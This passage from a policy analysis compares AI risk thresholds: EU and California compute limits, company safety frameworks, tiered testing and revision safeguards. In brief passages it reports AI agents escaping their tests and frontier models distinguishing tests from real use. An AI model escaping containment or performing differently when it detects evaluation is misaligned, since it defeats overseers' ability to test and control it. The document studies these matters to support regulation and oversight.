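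For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is therefore a third of that, 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would use 1% of the original compute and so miss the threshold, though Davidson and colleagues found that changes using this little compute can greatly improve a model. The Commission recognised that few modifications would meet the criterion at first.

A relative threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and stay below one third, although a new model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be well over the EU's threshold. The one-third criterion protects small companies from heavy duties when they adapt a large model, but it is a poor way to detect a dangerous new ability.

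### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below California's.

The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it each year. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state, normally every three months, so some of their duties apply before public release. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, draws on both SB 53 and the EU code, which suggests that a single document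 can cover much of what the two require.

The EU Commission can amend its figure more quickly than California can, but California has a fixed schedule for reviewing its own. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature then decides whether to make any changes.

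### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

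The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

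After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests, the Commission asked both companies for more information in October and again on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but admitted that her officials had sometimes learned of them from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Civil-society groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their compute use and test results, in an open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

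It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and legal experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* doubted that it applied. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer's legal duties could begin only once the failure they are meant to prevent has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the voluntary Code, which calls for evaluations throughout development, but this does not settle how far the Act extends.

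In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The dispute is over when the duties begin, not whether the models exceed 10^25, so even a successful case may leave the compute threshold untested.

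## What should stay fixed and what should change

In each of the nine cases, something stays constant while something else moves.

| Case | What stays fixed | What moves | What triggers the move | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | A score's rank within an age group | The raw score needed for a given IQ | The person's age, or a new reference sample | Test publishers |
| Milestone checklists | The share of children expected to pass, at least 75% | The tasks | The child's age, or new evidence about when children learn a skill | The CDC, on experts' advice |
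| Drug trials | The total risk of a false positive | The cut score | The share of the planned data collected | Statisticians, before the trial starts |
| AI agents on children's scales | The model and the tasks | The norms, and the limits on the agent | The age that researchers assign | The researchers |
| METR's time horizons | A 50% success rate | The tasks in the test | Models that solve nearly all the old tasks | METR |
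| Anthropic | The described abilities, between revisions | The tests, the argument for safety and the duty to delay | The model's abilities and use, and competitors' progress | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | The critical levels, throughout a model's lifecycle | The alert thresholds and the required safeguards | The pace of progress, the model's use and other public models | The company |
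| OpenAI | The High and Critical levels | The required safeguards and evidence | The level reached, and the next stage of use | The leadership, though the board can reverse its decisions |
| Compute laws | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | The abilities of the models that the figure covers | Better algorithms and larger training runs | Developers, in effect; the Commission and California's legislature can amend the figure |

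Psychologists, paediatricians and trial statisticians fix a quantity that matters to the decision, such as a rank or an error rate, and derive the cut score from it. AI companies fix the description of an ability, and lawmakers fix an amount of computation. Both are stand-ins for risk, and none of the AI rules sets an acceptable probability of harm. A statistician who changes a trial's cut score can prove that the overall risk of a false positive is still 5%, but an AI company that changes a test or a safeguard cannot prove that its risk is unchanged, because it never stated the risk it was trying to hold constant.

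Clinical trials and AI evaluations also differ in who may move the threshold. Trial statisticians set the threshold before they have any results, and an outside board applies it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI write their own rules, run most of their own tests and earn money from the models that pass.

### The case for fixed thresholds

With a fixed threshold, anyone can compare a new model's result with last year's and check whether the developer did what it promised. The developer also cannot raise the threshold when a valuable model reaches it.

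That temptation appears to be real. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks. Of the changes that affected what a company had to do, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. A Claude model classified the cases first, and Zhu, who also designed the classification rules, reviewed 244 of the 710 individually. Nobody else classified the changes independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is among the companies studied. The count also gives minor and major deletions equal weight. Still, the imbalance is too large for a few classification errors to reverse.

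Numerical commitments are the easiest to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared company policies in 2025, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. But xAI did not connect either number to a particular threat or safeguard. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would meet the limit, so meeting it gives people little reason to trust the model.

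### When a fixed test stops working

A fixed test is uninformative while models are too weak to solve any of it, and again once they solve nearly all of it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends testing in tiers. Testers start with cheap methods such as multiple-choice questions. They move to more realistic and expensive tests if the results are inconclusive, if the model scores too high for the test to measure its ability, or if the risk looks higher than expected. Several of the researchers work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

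They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval directs the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

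The quick test saves less time as models become more capable. Suppose it takes one day, a full test takes 15, and a developer checks 20 versions of its models a year. Running the full test on every version would take 300 days. If the quick test clears 16 versions, only the other four need the full test, and the total falls to 20 + 4 × 15 = 80 days. Once models improve so much that the quick test clears only two, the total rises to 20 + 18 × 15 = 290 days, and the developer might as well skip the quick test.

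Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden of a test against the size and capacity of the company. This makes sense when two tests are equally informative, but it is harder to defend when the less burdensome test is also less informative, because a small company's dangerous model can do as much harm as a large company's.

Tiered testing also relies on models performing as well as they can in the initial test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, points out that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing should therefore continue after a low score if other signs, such as the model's size or its predecessor's results, suggest it should have scored higher.

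### What a reassuring result is worth

The same test result can mean different things at different stages of development, even if the test works equally well at each. Suppose a test for a dangerous ability has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. As with screening tests for children, the reliability of a "not dangerous" result depends on how common the problem is. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models at an early stage, when 10% of them are dangerous, and at a later stage, when 60% are.

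| | 10% dangerous | 60% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 100 | 600 |
| Dangerous models that the test clears | 20 | 120 |
| Safe models that the test clears | 765 | 340 |
| Share of cleared models that are safe | 97% | 74% |

If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the last row is

((1 − *p*) × specificity) / ((1 − *p*) × specificity + *p* × (1 − sensitivity)).

With the same test and cut score, a developer that clears a model on this result is wrong roughly one time in 40 at the early stage and roughly one time in four at the later stage.

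Suppose the developer accepts at most a 5% chance that a model it clears is dangerous. This test meets that limit if the chance of danger was no more than 18% before testing. If the chance was 60%, the developer would need a test with a sensitivity of about 97% at the same specificity. It could also use several different, equally accurate tests. If their errors were independent, the chance of danger would fall from 60% to 26% after one reassuring result, to 8% after two and to 2% after three. In practice, tests tend to miss the same dangers, so three reassuring results would lower the chance by less.

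The developer could instead require three reassuring results at every stage. But a safe model has only a 61% chance (0.85³) of passing all three tests, so about 39% of safe models would be wrongly flagged. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable when 60% of models are dangerous, but it is hard to justify when one reassuring result is already enough.

There aren't 1,000 frontier models to count, however, so developers have to judge the starting probability from evidence such as training compute and earlier models' scores. A developer can release the model if it puts that probability at 10% but not if it puts it at 60%, so a developer that wants to release has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Developers should therefore write down the figure and the evidence for it before running the test.

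### Fixing the risk and deriving the threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes keeping the tolerated level of risk fixed, as other industries already do. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts to once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

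To apply the idea to AI, a developer or regulator would work in three steps:

1. Set a risk threshold, such as the greatest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm and estimates how likely each step is.
3. Use the risk model to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold.

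Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one extra attack a century. The model may then raise each group's chance by 0.01 ÷ 20, or 0.05 percentage points, to 0.15%. Researchers would still have to find out which test score corresponds to that much help.

If safeguards keep 18 of the 20 groups from using the model, it can be allowed to raise the other two groups' chance by 0.5 percentage points, to 0.6%. The safeguards thus allow a more capable model at the same tolerated risk. Campos and colleagues turn this relationship into paired thresholds, so that when a model reaches a certain ability, its safeguards must reach a corresponding strength. They add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice developers may have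 to limit the model's ability instead.

The capability threshold can therefore reasonably change with lifecycle stage. The threshold for misuse can be higher during internal use than after release because fewer attackers can reach the model. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes dividing a risk budget among the parts of an AI system, makes the general point that risk can change with the data, the computation, the algorithm or the conditions of use, and is not a property of the model alone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that existing thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve but provide little guidance on who may obtain the new abilities. It proposes using the same thresholds to decide who gets access.

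If a regulator expresses cyber and biological risks in the same unit, it can see whether a company is spending too much effort on one and too little on the other. Setting a limit on risk beforehand prevents a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is. Since the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can adopt better ones without waiting for a new rule.

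### How good the risk estimates are

The proposal depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. If the number of groups in the example could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the permitted increase in each group's chance ranges from 0.2 to 0.0125 percentage points, a factor of 16. Koessler and colleagues point out that few past incidents exist to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers.

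Developers would also have an incentive to make the estimates too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total. This makes deliberate manipulation harder but does not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If each of five assessors gives a probability 20% below the true one, the product is about a third of the true value (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

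For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop a release. Gekker and colleagues also favour relying mainly on capability thresholds.

Researchers have since made more detailed risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with historical rates of harm without language models, estimates how much AI adds, and has at least one expert review each scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares risk with and without AI for crimes such as phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small companies. These crimes happen often enough to leave useful records, but loss of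 control over an AI system has no comparable history. Risk thresholds will therefore probably become practical for ordinary cybercrime well before the catastrophes that worry regulators most.

Company thresholds are often too vague to connect to such a model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that many do not specify whether the AI's user is a novice or an expert. In the example, an expert group might start with a 5% chance of success instead of 0.1%, and the same AI could increase that chance by a very different amount.

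Companies have also made little progress on the first step, setting a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 4% on this step because terms such as "acceptable" let the company decide how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still rely mostly on capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margin that the EU's code requires.

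A precise limit can still permit too much total risk if it covers only one source of risk at a time. If each of 20 models may add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 18%. US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether its limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies seldom explain how they combine the different risks from even a single model.

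Both Koessler's and Campos's groups think regulators should ultimately set the tolerated risk, since the public bears the harm. Until regulators do, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own figure after consulting the public. Even a rough figure would at least let outsiders compare a developer's later decisions against it.

### Safeguards on revision

Thresholds set on weak evidence will need correcting, but a developer that can correct its thresholds can also change them to suit itself. It has less room to do this if it writes the rule for changes in advance. Drug trials do this with a spending function, which determines how the threshold for stopping early changes as data accumulate. AI companies have no rule as exact. Google DeepMind's rule for moving its alert thresholds, for example, lets the company judge when a move is justified.

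Campos and colleagues recommend settling the risk model, the tolerated level of risk and the thresholds before the final training run. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers would remain. This avoids later delays and commits the developer before it knows how valuable the model is. But Ziosi and colleagues question whether a developer can know enough at that stage to set its objectives. If the developer finds a new danger during the search, for instance, it has to revise its risk model.

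Requiring outside approval makes it harder to change a threshold for convenience. The EU's compute threshold has the strongest such protection, because either Parliament or the Council can block an amendment. But this also makes an outdated figure harder to correct. Outside experts can make mistakes too, as the disputed 50-word milestone shows.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and so can propose relaxing a rule that stands in the way of a decision he or she has to make. The board is a check on this, but it is part of the company that benefits. The dispute over version 3.0 arose because Anthropic withdrew the commitment to pause that GovAI describes in the original policy.

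Reporting results against both the old and the new threshold would show the effect of a change. Researchers measure how far IQ norms have drifted in a similar way, by giving the same people old and new tests. METR's two estimates of the doubling time served the same purpose when it revised its tasks. None of the AI rules in the table appears to require reporting against both thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, could have reported Gemini 3 Pro's result against the old weapons alert to show whether the model stayed below the new one only because of the 2025 revision.

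Existing laws require less than that. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a changed framework and justify the change, and companies that sign the EU's code must send each update to the AI Office. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of the individual changes. In the revisions Zhu studied, the companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes and did not mention 30% at all. They did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

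Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision since version 2.2, showing every change in wording. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full, and the markup showed all five significant changes. Without it, readers would have missed two of them or found only a vague description. The markup makes a weakened commitment easy to find, but it does not stop Anthropic from weakening one or show which models would now pass.

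Making thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten would address the imbalance that Zhu found. Some drug trials already require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. OpenAI's framework sets conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor, but Anthropic's approval procedure is the same whether a change loosens or tightens the policy. One simple rule would be to apply a stricter threshold immediately, but a looser one only to models whose tests begin after the change.

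In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before first having to meet it. Such a rule would have required Anthropic to meet the broader standard for the first model that needed ASL-3 security. Its reason for the change was plausible, so the rule might have forced it to spend money on unnecessary security. If loosening is too difficult, overly strict thresholds also accumulate, and a developer that expects this may avoid setting strict ones.

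### Stage and competition

A threshold tied to a system's stage changes when the system or its use changes, while one tied to competitors can change even if the model hasn't.

Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines that developers compare their models with: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A baseline such as the world before a certain date stays fixed, but the last two change with each release. If each new model is allowed to be 20% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the tenth could be about six times as risky as the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that people may come to accept an intolerable risk this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope", especially for downloadable models,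 which a developer cannot withdraw.

European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This comparison works if the existing system is already acceptably safe. A railway that the public has used for decades is a better baseline than an AI model released last month with poor safeguards.

Competitors' models still affect the consequences of a release, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that comparing models on release day is not enough, because users can fine-tune a downloadable model and remove its protections. It therefore recommends setting triggers for a new evaluation. Koessler and colleagues also see a danger in counting the models that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to.

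A developer can take competitors into account without changing its capability threshold. For some kinds of misuse, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both compare the help a model gives with a fixed baseline. A competitor's release may affect what the companies do once a model reaches the threshold, but not whether the model has reached it. If they also publish the results, a regulator can see how many dangerous models are in use, even when each company has concluded that its own model adds little risk.
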